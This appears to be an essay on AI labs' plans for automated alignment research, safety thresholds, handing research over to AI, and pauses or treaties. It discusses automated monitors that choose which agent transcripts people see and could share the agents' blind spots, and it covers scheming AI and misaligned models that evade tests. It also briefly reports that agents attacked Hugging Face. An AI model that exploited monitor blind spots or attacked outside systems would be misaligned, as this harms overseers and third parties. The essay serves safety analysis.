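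In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. The agreement on low risk supports the view that useful systems could still be safe enough in mid-2026, but the possible crossing of the threshold suggests that the situation was changing faster than Anthropic's public report indicated.

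### When systems get close to the edge

As its systems approach the upper edge of the band, a laboratory following the band plan can strengthen its limits, slow down, or stop using its most capable systems and give the work to weaker ones. OpenAI did all of these in the summer of 2026. On 20 July it shut down the service that ran its training environments, then restored it with much tighter restrictions. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, while it attacked its own research environments to find weaknesses and extended its monitoring. Some other work resumed under the new controls, and some remained paused.

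When OpenAI restricted only its strongest model, Astra, in August, most of the affected computing power shifted to other models. In the week after the restrictions took effect, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The amount used for other models rose by 17.2%, which replaced about 85% of what Astra had lost. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI concluded that computing power stays valuable under new controls, and that researchers will find other uses for it.

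This helps the band plan in one respect, since a laboratory that has to set aside its best model can keep its researchers busy with older ones. But the same substitution means that restricting one model may do little to slow the company. Training improvements discovered on a weaker model can often be used on a stronger one later. A laboratory that wanted to gain time for safety would have to decide in advance where the freed computing power should go. Astra's cut freed about 15% of OpenAI's total computing power for these workloads. A company that used 6% of its research computing power for safety would raise that share to about 21% by moving another 15% there.

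Both plans need time, and METR's estimate suggests how quickly it may be running out. A band that would have lasted twelve months at Anthropic's earlier pace would last about nine months at 1.3 times that pace, six at twice, and four at three times. Zvi argues that a simple extrapolation leaves less than a year before AI could carry out the whole cycle of improving itself. METR is more cautious. It saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next twelve months, but said its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information.

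The width of the band also differs between tasks. For alignment experiments with a fixed score, the band probably still existed in 2026, because Claude Sonnet 5 did useful alignment work without being Anthropic's most capable model. But if a task needs judgement that only the strongest models have, models may become dangerous before they become useful for it. Bowkis and colleagues expect alignment research to become harder to supervise as agents improve, because more capable agents can design more elaborate experiments and have more ways to misbehave. For tasks that need such judgement, the laboratory would need a stronger model and better checks at the same time.

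The timing of safeguards matters too. Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. According to Rodriguez, it plans by then to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring all of its internal AI development. In August Anthropic did not believe it had reached this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, read METR's November report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". If she is right, a company can find out too late that a safeguard was due. Tying safeguards to an earlier sign, such as the share of research that is automated, would allow for some measurement error.

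A bootstrapping laboratory has another problem with time. Its plan is first to show that Agent 0 is not scheming, and then to let it do much of the work on Agent 1. Companies, however, began using agents to build their next models without waiting for anyone to show this. According to the Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. If each counted as a successor, staff would have had roughly one or two months to assess it before the next arrived. Those models may differ too little for each to need a full assessment. But the plan calls for small steps so that people have a manageable amount to check each time, and short gaps between steps remove some of that advantage.

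A two-week pause gives people two more weeks to study Agent 0, whatever the pace of research, but it postpones more capabilities progress when research is faster. At twice the earlier pace, it postpones what used to take four weeks. That makes a pause more valuable for safety but also a bigger sacrifice for the company that takes it, particularly if its rivals continue.

A pause can also halt safety work by accident, because a company's most capable model may be both its most dangerous and its best at safety research. OpenAI avoided part of this problem by allowing some Astra experiments to continue between 20 July and 6 August, most of them to test its new safety and security measures. A bootstrapping laboratory would need such exceptions more than a band laboratory, which can give most of its safety tasks to other models. The exceptions would also create some risk, because the company would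 still be running the model it was worried about.

### When handing over would be justified

An alignment MVP does not by itself imply handoff, the point at which people stop playing a meaningful part in keeping the research sound. Carlsmith points out that an MVP may be safe only because people supervise it, and that this could remain true even for automated researchers much better than humans. People might, for instance, control the hidden tests or decide when a system may train its successor, and neither requires them to be better researchers than the AI.

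Clymer's two conditions for replacing human safety researchers with AI are that the AI is more capable than they are and at least as trustworthy. The standard therefore depends on how well the people would have done. A lab could justify handing over to an imperfect AI if its exhausted and rushed staff would do worse. But it would have to assess its staff honestly, and a lab that wants to move faster has a reason to underestimate them.

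Bowkis and colleagues' sketch sets a stricter standard for ability, because the laboratory hands over primary responsibility only when agents outperform people at every relevant alignment task. An AI that runs perfect experiments but chooses the wrong failures to study would not qualify. The sketch also requires that people can assess an agent's research well enough to judge its successor. After handoff, people no longer meaningfully make that judgement, so confidence in the agents' judgement would have to replace confidence in people's ability to check the work.

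OpenAI also says that whether and how to proceed with self-improving AI must depend on people's ability to preserve control and on informed democratic choices about the benefits and risks. This seems to leave little room for full handoff unless people can still reliably stop the process when they no longer contribute to the research. The condition on democratic choice is a reason to wait even when the agents are better researchers than the staff, since the public may want a say in whether a company uses them this way.

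On the public evidence, no company had met these conditions by November 2026. None of Anthropic's measured work was at AL5, and OpenAI's agents did very little high-level planning. In *TASTE*, the best model agreed with experienced safety researchers about which experiment was better only 60% of the time. The trust condition is further from being met, because standard tests have failed to distinguish ordinary models from deliberately misaligned ones. If critics are right that an AI able to do serious science will tend to scheme, the added ability that qualified an agent as a researcher would also make it less trustworthy.

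People may nevertheless hand over much of the work without deciding to. In an October report on its own workforce, Anthropic found that its agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. Without those waits, an agent could finish the same session in a fifth of the time. The delay from each approval step is easier to see than the benefit, because a good review often ends with no change. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code had already become the constraint at Anthropic.

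Monitoring also now relies on AI systems. Anthropic's second monitoring system, which reviews what agents did after they finish, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious reach a person. This may be a sensible use of scarce human attention, but it leaves AI systems to choose which cases people see. If those systems shared a blind spot with the agents, the people reading the 50 cases would have no way of knowing. A laboratory could estimate how often the systems miss serious cases by having staff also read a random sample of transcripts, including some that no system had flagged.

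Carlsmith leaves open how much work people should keep when they could still add something, since a little extra safety may cost the laboratory some of its lead. Suppose human review would cut the chance that a laboratory's next system has a disastrous fault from 4% to 3%. The delay would raise the chance that a careless rival gets there first from 10% to 15%, and the rival's system would be disastrous one time in five. The total risk is then:

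with review: 0.15 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.03 ≈ 5.6%

without review: 0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.04 = 5.6%

In this example, keeping or dropping the review makes almost no difference to the total risk, although the review removes a quarter of the laboratory's own faults. If the rival's system would be disastrous one time in ten, the total risk is about 4.1% with the review and 4.6% without it. If the figure is four in ten, the risk is about 8.6% with the review and 7.6% without it. A company deciding on handoff would therefore rely partly on a guess about how careless its rivals are, and a company that is ahead has an incentive to guess high. An agreement that slowed the rivals down would remove most of the case for dropping the review.

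### If neither plan works

If people cannot build an alignment MVP, or build one that cannot get them to a safe superintelligence, Carlsmith thinks their remaining options are never to build superintelligence or to turn to enhanced human researchers, for example through brain emulation. He worries that even the second option would require too much restraint in AI development if progress is fast.

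Either choice therefore requires a pause much longer than two weeks, and events in 2026 gave some indication of how much support there is for one. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. Trump dismissed fears about AI's risks as "a hoax" (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*). OpenAI's chief scientist had also called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). The companies' support is a change from earlier years, but any one of them can end a voluntary slowdown.

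After OpenAI restricted Astra, most of the freed computing power went to other models, so a treaty that restricted only the most capable models might barely slow much of the research. A more effective agreement would limit the total computing power available for building stronger systems, or require companies to use a share of it for safety. Either would need inspectors who could see how a laboratory was using its machines.

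METR's work at Anthropic is a small example of what inspection might involve. With good access, METR, an outside group, estimated the company's pace in 11 weeks and contradicted its public report, which METR thought understated the acceleration. But METR could not publish most of its evidence, because the details might help other companies go faster. The problem would be worse for rival governments, since each would have to let the other's inspectors see such details or trust a third party to look. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to its employees', which could show whether continuous inspection is practical.

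Laboratories could continue to use existing systems during a pause in building stronger ones. If a laboratory stayed at a capability it had good reason to consider inside the band, its agents could keep repairing software, designing ways to verify the agreement and helping with the biology that brain emulation requires. The band's upper edge could still fall during the pause, for instance if someone found a way to get dangerous behaviour from an old model or removed one of its limits, so staff would have to keep testing. The pause would also give a bootstrapping laboratory time to study Agent 0 without having to decide about Agent 1.

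Carlsmith thinks automated research could help bring about such a pause by producing evidence of the danger, and the events of 2026 suggest that evidence can influence people. OpenAI stopped some training after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and METR's report led several researchers to expect faster progress than they had before. But OpenAI stopped that training for only two weeks, and evidence strong enough to justify stopping for years may not exist until the systems that provide it are already difficult to contain.
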